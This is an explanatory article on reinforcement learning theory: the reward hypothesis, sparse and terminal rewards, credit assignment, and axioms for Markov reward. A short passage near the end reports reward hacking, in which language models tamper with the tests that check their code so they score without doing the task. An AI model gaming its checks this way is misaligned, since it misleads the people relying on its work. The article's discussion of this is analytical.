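# The reward hypothesis and the difficulty of learning from sparse, end-of-episode reward

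## Agents, episodes, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trying actions and receiving a reward, a number that scores the result, without being shown the right action. A chess program trained this way plays many games and receives only the information of whether it won each one. A language model trained this way writes a solution to a mathematics problem and gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct. The approach rests on the reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of rewards. Even where the claim holds, a program that learns only from rewards gets less information than one that sees correct answers, especially when reward is rare or comes only once, at the end of a long attempt.

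The learner, or agent, interacts in steps with its environment, which is everything outside it. At each step the learner observes the situation and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat with a target of 70°F. The observation is the room's temperature, say 65°F, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. Heating a cold room and leaving the heater off in a warm one bring more reward, so over many attempts the learning algorithm makes those actions more likely.

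Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, treat anything the learner cannot change at will as part of its environment. This includes a robot's own motors, even though they are part of its body, and the calculation of the reward. A learner may know exactly how the reward is calculated, but the task can still be hard, much as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

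### The terms, with their formulas

The *state* $s_t$ is the description of the situation on which the learner acts at step $t$. Standard theory asks that it have the Markov property:

$$\Pr(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t) = \Pr(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t, a_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the action and $r_t$ is the reward that follows it. The condition means that, given the present state and action, the earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next. A state that contains only the room temperature can fail this condition, because a radiator that has been on for ten minutes keeps heating the room after it is switched off. Adding the radiator's temperature to the state fixes this.

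A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a task that a set of states, a set of actions, a starting rule and one table of probabilities describe completely:

$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \Pr(s_{t+1} = s',\ r_t = r \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

The table gives the probability of each next state and reward after each action in each state. Because the reward depends only on the most recent step, it is called a Markov reward. The learner often sees only part of the state. For example, a robot in a maze may see only the corridor ahead, and two corridors that look alike can require different turns.

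A *policy* is the rule, usually probabilistic, by which the learner chooses actions:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr(a_t = a \mid s_t = s).$$

Training changes the policy and leaves the MDP as it was.

An *episode* is one complete attempt at the task, from start to finish, and its length in steps is the *horizon*, $H$:

$$\tau = (s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, s_H, a_H, r_H).$$

A *rollout* is the recorded states and actions of an episode that the current policy produced. A chess game is a natural episode, but a thermostat runs indefinitely, so an engineer who wants episodes has to divide its operation into days or weeks. The engineer also chooses what counts as a step. In the usual setup for training language models on human preferences, as Lambert describes it, the whole response to a prompt is a single action, so the horizon is 1. If each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as an action instead, the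 same response has a horizon of several hundred.

The *return* from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the end, with later ones possibly counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{H-t} r_H.$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) explains that discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends and favours reaching rewards sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after a delay of 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. When the horizon is fixed and known, $\gamma$ can be set to 1, as in the calculations on the two running examples below.

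A *value function* is the return to expect from a given state, or from a given action in a state, if the learner follows policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad q_\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a].$$

The *advantage* of an action is the difference between the two:

$$A_\pi(s, a) = q_\pi(s, a) - v_\pi(s).$$

An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average from the same state. Most current training methods make the policy more likely to choose actions with positive advantage, so they cannot learn from a task in which every advantage is zero.

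Such tasks are easy to build by accident. Sutton and Barto set an exercise about a robot that gets +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. After much training, it is no better at escaping. If even random wandering eventually finds the exit, a run of 20 steps and a run of 20,000 both have a return of 1. Every state then has value 1 and every action has advantage 0, so the reward doesn't reflect the designer's wish for speed. The designer could fix this with a reward of −1 per step, which would give the two runs returns of −20 and −20,000, or with a discount factor below 1.

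### Sparse, delayed and terminal reward

People often use one name for three different properties of a reward. A reward is *sparse* if it is zero or uninformative for nearly everything the learner does, so that few behaviours earn any. It is *delayed* if it comes long after the action that earned it. It is *terminal* if it comes only when the episode ends. A terminal reward is also called outcome feedback.

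Researchers use "sparse" and "delayed" reward in different ways. In *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025), *delayed* means that reward comes only at the end of an episode, and *sparse* covers everything between that and immediate reward. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that "delayed reward" refers to two problems. In one, the designer cannot score individual moves and so puts all the reward into the final step, as with the result of a chess match. In the other, each step has its own score, but the learner receives it some steps late. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) criticize the literature for confusing sparse with delayed reward. They define delay as when actions often affect outcomes, but late, and sparsity as when most actions have no effect on outcomes.

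Each property can occur alone. In *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024), a benchmark for heating and cooling control, a change in water temperature affects the energy bill at the next step but can take several steps to affect comfort, because the building stores heat. Despite this delay, the reward is neither sparse nor terminal, since the controller receives one at every step and nearly any setting earns a different amount.

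Rewards can be sparse without being delayed. An example is a maze with a keypad at each junction, where one code in a thousand earns a robot a reward of 1 and the robot moves on whichever code it enters. Rewards are very rare, but each one comes immediately after the action that earned it and doesn't depend on how the run ends.

In a slightly artificial version of chess, the reward can be terminal without being delayed or sparse. Each episode is the last move of a game, starting from a position where a good share of the legal moves give checkmate. The reward comes at the end of the episode, but it isn't delayed because the episode lasts one move, and it isn't sparse because many moves earn it.

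In full-length chess, the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. This reward is terminal, and it is delayed because an opening mistake may lose the game forty moves later. Whether it is also sparse depends on the opponent. Against an equal, the learner wins some games and loses others, so the results help distinguish better play from worse. A beginner who plays only grandmasters gets −1 every time and lacks that information. Sparsity therefore depends on both the reward and the policy, and it can disappear as the policy improves, even though the reward remains terminal.

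In the ordinary maze with +1 at the exit, the reward is sparse, delayed and terminal if the exit is hard to find and the designer stops each run after, say, 100 steps. Giving the robot −1 per step does not help much in this case. The robot receives a reward at every step, but every failed run totals −100, so these frequent rewards give it no way to tell better runs from worse ones until it first reaches the exit.

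*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) presents a model simple enough to solve with pen and paper. A learner commits to a series of velocities and earns most of its reward only if it ends near a target. Learning time grew exponentially with the initial distance from the target and with the number of spatial dimensions in which the learner could miss. It did not grow with the number of steps. Having the reward at the end added only a second, fairly quick phase, in which a learner that already hit the target straightened its path.

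That is good evidence that rare rewards and late rewards cause different problems, but weaker evidence that late rewards add little difficulty. The equations describe the average update over many episodes, so they leave out the effects of chance in individual episodes. A single reward at the end of a long episode mixes those effects with the effects of every action. Each step in the model also has its own parameters, and no action affects how the target moves. Vastola and Rajan do not claim that the result holds in all environments.

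### Two running examples

Two small tasks recur in later sections, which compute with them. In the *all-or-nothing task* the learner makes ten two-way choices and receives a reward of 1 at the end only if all ten are right. In the *total-score task* it makes $H$ two-way choices and learns at the end what share of them were right. Writing $c_t = 1$ for a right choice at step $t$ and $c_t = 0$ for a wrong one, the two rewards are

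$$R_{\text{all}} = c_1 c_2 \cdots c_{10}, \qquad R_{\text{total}} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_H}{H}.$$

Both rewards are terminal, so the delay between choice and reward is longest for the first choice. Only the all-or-nothing reward is sparse. A learner that flips a coin at each step has a *pass rate*, the probability of succeeding in one attempt, of $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024.

For the coin-flipper, the advantage of a right choice depends on earlier choices in the all-or-nothing task but not in the total-score task. In the all-or-nothing task, the value at the start is 1/1,024, and a right first choice raises it to 1/512, an advantage of about 0.001. After nine right choices the value is 1/2, and a right tenth choice has an advantage of 1/2. After one wrong choice the value is 0, and later choices make no difference. In the total-score task, a right choice has an advantage of $1/(2H)$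 at every step, which is 0.05 for ten choices.

Suppose the all-or-nothing task instead gave a reward after every choice, 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the coin-flipper's first episode brought the rewards 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Each 1 confirms a choice, and each 0 shows that the other option was right, because there are only two. The learner can then keep its choices at steps 1, 3, 4, 7, 9 and 10, reverse the other four, and make no mistakes in the second episode. This works provided the right choices stay the same between episodes and the episode runs its full length after a mistake. With the original reward, a first episode that ends in 0 rules out only one of the 1,024 possible sequences.

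An intermediate scheme gives the learner credit only up to its first mistake. One episode then reveals the right choices up to and including that step, about two on average for a learner that chooses by coin flip. A learner that remembers them needs five or six episodes to work out all ten.

Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a close relative of these tasks: reversing a string of tokens that each take one of two values. The right output changes with the input, so the network must learn a rule, whereas the all-or-nothing task requires one fixed sequence. When every token of a ten-token string earned its own score, all four training methods in the comparison reduced the share of wrong tokens to 1%, the fastest in 58 training steps and the slowest in 904. When only a perfect string earned a reward, GRPO,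 a common method for language models, still got 50.4% of strings wrong at the end of training, two other methods got more than 95% wrong, and Kaddour's own method got 7.4% wrong. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 1%, because one bad token makes a whole string wrong, but an error rate above 95% is a failure on any measure. The results also show that how much a learner extracts from a sparse terminal reward depends a good deal on the training method.

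### The order of the questions

Training from reward raises four questions, and answering them in order saves work. The first is whether the designer can write the goal down as a reward. If so, the second is whether the signal gives a score for each step, a total score, or a single bit for the whole attempt. The third is whether the learner, starting from its current policy, will ever receive a reward. If it does, the fourth is which steps were responsible for it.

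People often confuse exploration with *credit assignment*, because a failure of either looks like a learner that does not improve. Pignatelli and colleagues separate them with a task in which the learner must pick up a key and then open a door to reach a reward. Getting through the door for the first time is a matter of exploration, which at that stage depends largely on chance. Credit assignment is working out from the record of past attempts that the key mattered. They argue that once the rollouts contain enough successes, a lack of progress is due to credit assignment, though how many successes are enough is an open question.

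A training run's log helps locate the problem. If the return rises but the behaviour gets no closer to what the designer wanted, the reward does not express the goal. If the return is the same in every rollout, there is nothing to learn from, either because no attempt succeeds or because, as in the maze exercise, every attempt scores the same. If successes occur regularly but never become more common, the next thing to examine is how the training method divides credit among the steps.

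## What the reward hypothesis claims and when it holds

According to Taha in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004, and Michael Littman, another reinforcement learning researcher, later lectured on it. Sutton and Barto included it in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, but their notes credit Littman with suggesting it.

Sutton's hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought ..." maximizing "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward. Nearly every phrase in this statement involves an assumption.

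*Goals and purposes.* The hypothesis covers "all" goals, so a single goal that does not fit would refute it. It does not define a goal, which could be one best way of behaving, a ranking of behaviours, or a ranking of the outcomes that behaviour leads to.

The reward hypothesis concerns only expected reward, which is the average over chance. A policy that earns 10 every time is therefore exactly as good as one that earns 0 or 20 on a fair coin flip. A designer who prefers the steady policy has to build that preference into the rewards, for instance by scoring the lucky outcome at 15 instead of 20.

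The *cumulative sum* adds up the rewards received at different moments. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that gets +1 for each empty soda can it collects, so five cans are worth five times as much as one. A designer who needs only one can has to choose different rewards.

A *received scalar signal* is a single number that the learner either receives or can compute from what it observes. Because the reward is one number, the designer of a heating controller has to decide how much discomfort a unit of energy is worth. The reward need not feel like anything. Taha gives the example of an athlete who endures pain in training for a later goal, so that the reward and the sensation are opposed.

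The loosest phrase is "well thought of", because it does not settle how closely the rewards have to match the goal.

### A reading that makes the hypothesis trivial

Suppose that a goal is just a fixed policy $\pi^*$ that names one action for each state. The designer can then reward agreement with it:

$$r(s, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi^*(s), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Over $H$ steps, $\pi^*$ has a return of $H$, and a learner that departs from it even once gets less. The recipe works for every policy of this kind in every environment, so on this reading the hypothesis is true of all such goals. It fails only for policies that are meant to be random. In rock-paper-scissors, no fixed reward for each move can make an even mixture of the three better than always playing the move with the highest reward, because the mixture's expected reward is the average of the three.

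In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) accept that a reward can be designed to encode any behaviour, such as a reward for each correctly identified object. This result is uninteresting because the designer must already know the right action in every state, and the agent only learns to reproduce those actions. Such a reward also fails when circumstances change. If someone blocks a corridor in a maze, a robot rewarded for following the old route is still rewarded for walking into the obstruction.

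Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them and still lose the game. A reward for agreeing with a fixed policy specifies only how to act. The hypothesis is interesting only when the designer can recognize a good outcome without knowing how to reach it, as someone can hear a combination lock click open without knowing the combination.

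### Goals as preferences over histories

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) define each phrase of Sutton's sentence exactly and work out which goals fit. They start from *histories*, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. A *transition*, $t$, is one observation and the action that follows it. The history $t \cdot h$ is the transition $t$ followed by the history $h$, and $\varepsilon$ is the empty history.

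On their account, a goal is a preference between distributions of histories, for example a 70% chance of one history and a 30% chance of another. Distributions are necessary because the same policy can lead to different histories by luck. The statement $A \succsim B$ means that whoever holds the goal likes distribution $A$ at least as much as $B$, and $A \sim B$ means they like the two equally.

This definition keeps the goal separate from the environment. A chess player prefers histories that end in winning, whoever the opponent is, and the opponent affects only which histories the player can bring about. The learner therefore still has to work out how to achieve the goal, whereas a goal defined as a policy would already specify what to do. However, the definition treats two policies that produce the same histories as equally good, so it doesn't cover the goal of a designer who cares what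 a guard robot would do in a fire that never breaks out.

On the reward side, Bowling and colleagues let the discount factor vary with the transition. The value of policy $\pi$ over $n$ steps is

$$V_n^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\cdots\gamma(t_{i-1})\, r(t_i)\right],$$

where each $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$ everywhere this is a plain total, and with a constant below 1 it is the usual discounted return. A transition with $\gamma = 0$ ends an episode, since nothing after it counts.

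One policy is at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, its value is never lower. This definition applies to tasks that never end. For example, a policy that earns 0.5 per step is better than one that earns a bonus of 10 at the start and 0.4 per step, because its total is higher at every step after the 100th. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that for every goal there are functions $r$ and $\gamma$ that rank policies as the goal does.

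### Four axioms and what they give

Four of the conditions come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who used them to describe rational choice under uncertainty.

*Completeness* requires that for any $A$ and $B$, either $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both. A diner choosing between soup and salad may prefer one or be indifferent, but the axiom rules out being unable to compare them. Adding free bread to the soup would settle the choice for an indifferent diner, but might not for one who can't compare the two. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that every goal satisfies completeness, and ask what common scale could be used to compare a walk on the beach with breakfast.

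*Transitivity* means that if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. For example, a diner who prefers soup to salad and salad to pie also prefers soup to pie. No set of scores can match preferences that form a cycle.

The *independence* axiom requires that $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$, for any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. In Bowling and colleagues' example, one coin gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and a second coin with the same odds gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, because it gives a better result on heads and the same result on tails.

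*Continuity* means that if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then for some probability $p$ the mixture $pA + (1-p)C$ is as good as $B$. Suppose someone prefers a sunny day at the beach to a day at home, and a day at home to a rainy day at the beach. At some chance of sun, they will find the trip and the day at home equally attractive. If that chance is 70%, then on a scale where the rainy trip is 0 and the sunny one is 1, the day at home is worth 0.7. Choices between gambles therefore give outcomes numerical values as well as a ranking.

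Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a *utility function* $u$ that gives the better distribution the higher number, where the utility of a distribution is the average utility of its histories. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so Bowling and colleagues set $u(\varepsilon) = 0$.

A utility covers a whole history, whereas a learner receives rewards step by step. The conversion is easy if the reward for a transition may depend on everything before it:

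$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

Each reward is the change in utility that the latest transition brings. Over three steps the sum is

$$[u(t_1) - 0] + [u(t_1 t_2) - u(t_1)] + [u(t_1 t_2 t_3) - u(t_1 t_2)] = u(t_1 t_2 t_3).$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the return equals the utility of the full history. The four axioms are therefore enough for the hypothesis to hold, as long as the reward can depend on the whole history.

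Computing a reward that depends on the whole history requires a complete record of the past. Bowling and colleagues point out that such a reward may be impossible for any agent or observer with limited memory to compute. It also falls outside the usual theory of Markov decision processes, which assumes a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step.

### What the fifth axiom adds

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom that they call *temporal γ-indifference*. For every transition $t$ there must be a number $\gamma(t)$ from 0 to 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

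$$p\,(t \cdot A) + (1-p)\,B \;\sim\; p\,(t \cdot B) + (1-p)\,A, \qquad \text{where } p = \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}.$$

The formula is easier to read in terms of utility:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

Adding the same transition to the start of two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that transition.

Suppose that $t$ is an hour's wait, $A$ is a good meal and $B$ is a poor one, and that a person can choose between two fair coin flips. The first gives either the good meal after the wait or the poor meal at once. The second gives either the poor meal after the wait or the good meal at once. If $\gamma(t) = 1$, the person must be indifferent between the flips, because both give the same chance of a wait and the same chance of each meal, and it must not matter which meal is delayed. Someone who prefers the second flip, because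 it never delays the good meal, needs $\gamma(t) < 1$.

An earlier axiom from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh required only that adding the same first step to two options never reverse the preference between them. Bowling and colleagues show that this axiom gives the same kind of formula, but with factors that can exceed 1, which their own axiom rules out. When a step's factor exceeds 1, the rewards after it count for more.

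The *Markov reward theorem* states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a utility function $u$, a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ such that $u$ represents the preferences as before, $u(\varepsilon) = 0$, and

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

A history is worth the reward for its first transition plus the discounted worth of the rest. Applying the formula again to the rest, and then to what remains, gives the familiar discounted sum:

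$$u(t_1 t_2 t_3) = r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3).$$

The main step of the proof is short. Define $r(t)$ as $u(t)$, the utility of the history that contains only $t$. Then take the fifth axiom with $A = h$ and $B = \varepsilon$. Since the two sides are equally good, their utilities are equal:

$$p\,u(t \cdot h) + 0 = p\,u(t) + (1-p)\,u(h).$$

Dividing by $p$ gives the theorem's formula, because $(1-p)/p = \gamma(t)$. Conversely, the formula implies that $u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)u(A) = r(t)$ for every $A$, and rearranging this gives the axiom.

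Bowling and colleagues also formalize the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The deduction is therefore sound, so anyone who rejects their conclusion has to dispute the definitions or the axioms.

### A worked example

Let $x$ be sweeping a floor and $y$ be mopping it. A designer gives the empty history a utility of 0, sweeping 1, mopping 2, and sweeping twice 1.5. If the designer's preferences satisfy the axioms, these values determine the rest:

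$$r(x) = u(x) = 1, \qquad 1.5 = 1 + \gamma(x) \cdot 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \gamma(x) = 0.5, \qquad u(x \cdot y) = 1 + 0.5 \cdot 2 = 2.$$

Since a second sweep is worth half as much as a first, anything else that follows a sweep must also be worth half its usual value. Sweeping and then mopping is therefore worth 2, the same as mopping alone.

A designer might well value sweeping and then mopping at 5, because mopping works much better on a swept floor. That value would require $\gamma(x) = 2$, which is outside the permitted range and contradicts the 0.5 that follows from sweeping twice, so no Markov reward can express this designer's preferences.

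With $r(x) = 1$, $r(y) = 2$ and $\gamma(x) = 0.9$, the substitute reward still ranks certain outcomes in the order the designer wanted: sweeping is worth 1, sweeping twice 1.9, mopping 2, and sweeping then mopping 2.8. But it gets gambles wrong. The designer prefers an even chance of the full clean or nothing, worth 2.5, to a certain mopping, worth 2. Under the substitute reward the gamble is worth only 1.4, so a robot that maximizes this reward chooses mopping. The designer may not mind if the robot's actions have predictable results.

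The designer can also fix the problem exactly by including in the observation whether someone has already swept the floor. Mopping a swept floor and mopping an unswept one are then different transitions. With no discounting, the designer can give a reward of 1 for a first sweep, 0.5 for sweeping a swept floor, 2 for mopping an unswept floor and 4 for mopping a swept one. These rewards produce every intended value, including the 5. Whether a goal has a Markov reward therefore depends partly on what the observations contain.

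Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that constructs $r$ and $\gamma$ from a designer's preferences. It sorts short histories from worst to best, finds the break-even gambles by repeated halving, and sets $\gamma(t) = u(t \cdot t)/u(t) - 1$. The amount of work grows only slightly faster than the number of observation-action pairs.

The algorithm has two practical limits. First, it compares only single transitions and the same transition repeated, so it relies on the axioms without testing them. In this example, it would set $\gamma(x)$ to 0.5 without checking the value of sweeping followed by mopping. Second, its formula for $\gamma$ divides by the value of a single transition, which is zero at nearly every step if the reward is sparse. A designer can address both limits by also valuing a few mixed histories. If two of them imply different discounts for the same step, such as 0.5 and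 2 in this example, the goal does not fit a Markov reward on those observations.

### When the designer holds the goal

So far the agent's own observations have defined the histories. In most applications, the goal is the designer's rather than the learning agent's. Bowling and colleagues call these *objective goals*, and the theorem still holds if the histories consist of what the designer observes. The designer computes each reward, applies the discounts, and sends the agent the result.

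The designer may see more than the agent does. In the cleaning example, a person can see whether someone has swept the floor, while the robot may have no sensor for it. The reward the person gives is Markov, since it depends only on what the person sees at that step. But if the robot doesn't remember sweeping, the same action earns 2 on some days and 4 on others in situations that look the same to it. The reward expresses the goal exactly but is harder for the robot to learn from.

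### Is the hypothesis true?

Skalse and Abate prove in *The Reward Hypothesis is False* that no scalar Markov reward can express certain tasks that involve several objectives, aversion to risk, or conditions about what is possible. Bowling and colleagues agree that some goals of the first two types violate their own axioms. The two groups' mathematical results are compatible, but they disagree about whether to count such goals against the hypothesis or to treat the axioms as its conditions.

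Sutton's sentence is about "all" goals, so Skalse and Abate have the stronger argument against it if the reward must be Markov and the observations are fixed. The conditional version of the hypothesis is more useful to a designer because it identifies what to check. Abel and colleagues draw a similar practical conclusion. They regard the hypothesis as an idea that was meant to organize research and did so successfully, and they ask designers to be aware of what they give up when they write a reward.

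Psychologists have documented many departures from the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms in people's choices, but this evidence does not settle whether the reward hypothesis holds. Bowling and colleagues argue that how people behave in pursuit of a goal is separate from whether they can state the goal rationally. This argument works for a chess player who blunders, but it is weaker for someone who breaks an axiom, thinks it over and stands by the choice, because that person's considered goal may itself violate the axioms.

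### "Reward is enough" is a different claim

Silver and colleagues, including Sutton, proposed that maximizing reward is enough to account for intelligence and the abilities that go with it. They warn against confusing this with the reward hypothesis, which is about whether a suitable reward exists for a given goal. Their proposal concerns the abilities an agent develops while maximizing some reward, even a very simple one.

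Silver and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it would have to recognize pebbles, travel to beaches, understand tides and persuade people to help. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a program whose only reward was the result of each game. In Go, it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems, and the same method worked for chess. They acknowledge that such games are far narrower than the natural world. Their claim is also hard to test, since a supporter can attribute any missing ability to an environment too simple to require it.

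Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that reward maximization fails to explain many activities, including language, learning and social intelligence. He traces the idea to the self-interested "economic man" of political economy and finds that it overlaps substantially with radical behaviourism, B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which looked for the causes of behaviour in the environment and treated thoughts and feelings as further behaviour to explain. The psychologist Stephen Hanson raised a related objection when he interviewed Sutton for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). He asked what reward could explain how children acquire grammar, when they often ignore their parents' corrections, and why *Reward is enough* had so little about internal models of the world.

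Sutton answered that reinforcement learning researchers do study what goes on inside the learner, and that an agent needs a model to get reward. He said the paper left out how to build one because reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". This answers the complaint about models but also narrows the claim. A reward can specify what a learner has to achieve while giving it very little help in achieving it.

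### Whether trained agents want reward

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a program trained to maximize reward need not want reward. In deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks, the training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network's parameters. If a robot gets a reward after picking up trash, the update strengthens whatever computations led it to recognize the trash and go towards it. The robot may then seek trash without caring about the reward signal, which it may never observe. Turner therefore expects that such agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake.

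Turner also denies that reward is best understood as a measure of how good an outcome is. This is compatible with the Markov reward theorem, in which $r(t)$ is the utility of a one-step history. The theorem is about how a designer can use reward to write down a goal, while Turner is describing how reward affects a network during training.

Critics reply that some agents do optimize reward, such as a program that predicts the reward of each possible plan and chooses the plan with the highest. They also point to reward hacking, in which language models score well without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that check their code. Reward hacking is weaker evidence than it seems, because training that rewards tampering would reinforce it whether or not the model was pursuing a high score. A better test would put the model in a new setting where tampering no longer raises the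 score but something else does. A model that pursues the score would look for the new method rather than keep tampering out of habit.

Turner is right that the definition of reinforcement learning does not imply that trained agents want reward. The prediction that they won't primarily value reward is a separate, empirical claim, which the definition doesn't support either. The reward hypothesis has no bearing on the dispute, because whether it holds does not depend on anyone having trained an agent.

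### Expressing a goal and learning it

The reward hypothesis does not guarantee that a learner can reach the goal. Silver and colleagues make no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They treat intermediate rewards as essential when experience is very long or endless.

The all-or-nothing task shows the gap. Its goal is simple to express, and the reward is Markov as long as the state records whether the learner has made a mistake so far. If the task grows from ten two-way choices to fifty, the reward stays just as simple, but a learner that flips a coin for each choice succeeds once in $2^{50}$ attempts, or about $10^{15}$. At a million attempts per second, it would wait an average of 36 years for its first reward.

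## Checking whether a particular goal can be written as one reward

To check a goal, a designer can rank a few behaviours or outcomes and look for a set of rankings that no single reward could reproduce. If one exists, the goal breaks one of the five axioms or one of the definitions behind them. The remedy depends on which one it breaks, and every remedy has a drawback.

### When the right action depends on an earlier one

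Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. The designer wants it to press red in one room and blue in the other, but doesn't mind which room gets red. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a task of this kind to show that some goals cannot be written as a Markov reward.

Let $V_{RB}$ be the value of always pressing red in the first room and blue in the second, and name the other three policies in the same way. The buttons do not affect where the robot goes, so each policy's value is the sum of a part from each room. It follows that

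$$V_{RB} + V_{BR} = V_{RR} + V_{BB},$$

because each side counts red once and blue once in each room. If the two policies on the left were both better than the two on the right, the left side would be larger, which is impossible.

This goal breaks the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, because changing the first step reverses the preference between two futures. Blue is the better choice in the next room if the first choice was red, and red is better if the first choice was blue.

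The usual fix is to put the relevant history into the state. If the state records the last button pressed, a reward of 1 for each press that differs from the last one expresses the goal exactly. Remembering one press doubles the number of states, and remembering ten multiplies it by 1,024. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that should go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, so the state only needs to add the robot's direction.

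Another repair keeps the same states but gives the robot two rewards, each with a minimum total. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) works through the same task with a discount factor of 0.9. In terms of the buttons, red earns (0, 0) and blue earns (1, −1). The first total must be at least 2 and the second at least −8. Never pressing blue gives (0, 0), which misses the first minimum, and always pressing it gives (10, −10), which misses the second. Pressing blue in only one room gives about (5.3, −5.3) or (4.7, −4.7), depending on the room, and meets both minimums.

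However, a robot that flips a coin before every press also meets the minimums, averaging (5, −5), even though it often presses the same colour twice in a row. Miura's general result covers only policies without randomness, and it may require as many separate rewards as there are unacceptable policies.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that either finds a suitable Markov reward or determines that none exists. The designer supplies a model of the environment and a list of acceptable policies. The algorithm calculates how often each policy takes each action in each state. It then searches for rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and better than any other policy that differs from one of them in a single action. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

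"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" tests random lists of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some lists had no suitable Markov reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. The paper also proves that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without having one that works in both.

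### Tasks with several stages

For many goals, the only part of the past that matters is which of a few stages the agent has reached. Suppose a robot has to collect the post, then take it to the office, and never enter the laboratory. A *reward machine* tracks whether the robot has the post, has delivered it or has entered the laboratory, and gives a reward of 1 when the robot moves from "has the post" to "delivered". In a building with 100 locations, the learner then has to distinguish about 200 situations before the episode ends (each location with or without the post), instead of a separate one for every possible route.

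A designer can also write such a task as a formula in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Software can then translate the formula into stages. The designer still has to supply reliable detectors for events such as picking up the post, and a complicated formula can require a great many stages.

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, object that the rules for moving between stages are fixed, whereas an animal's thirst, for example, changes over time. They propose to drop reward and maximize the probability of reaching a goal before violating a constraint. From state $s$, that probability is

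$$\kappa(s) = \max_a \Big[ f_1(s,a) + f_2(s,a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \kappa(s') \Big],$$

where $f_1$ is the probability of reaching the goal at this step without a violation, and $f_2$ is the probability that neither event happens. This is also the formula for an ordinary value with reward $f_1$ and a discount of $f_2$ that varies from step to step, which the Markov reward theorem allows. For a single goal, their method therefore expresses nothing that a reward could not. Its advantages are that the results are easier to interpret, since they give the probabilities of success and violation separately, and that an agent can reuse them in other tasks.

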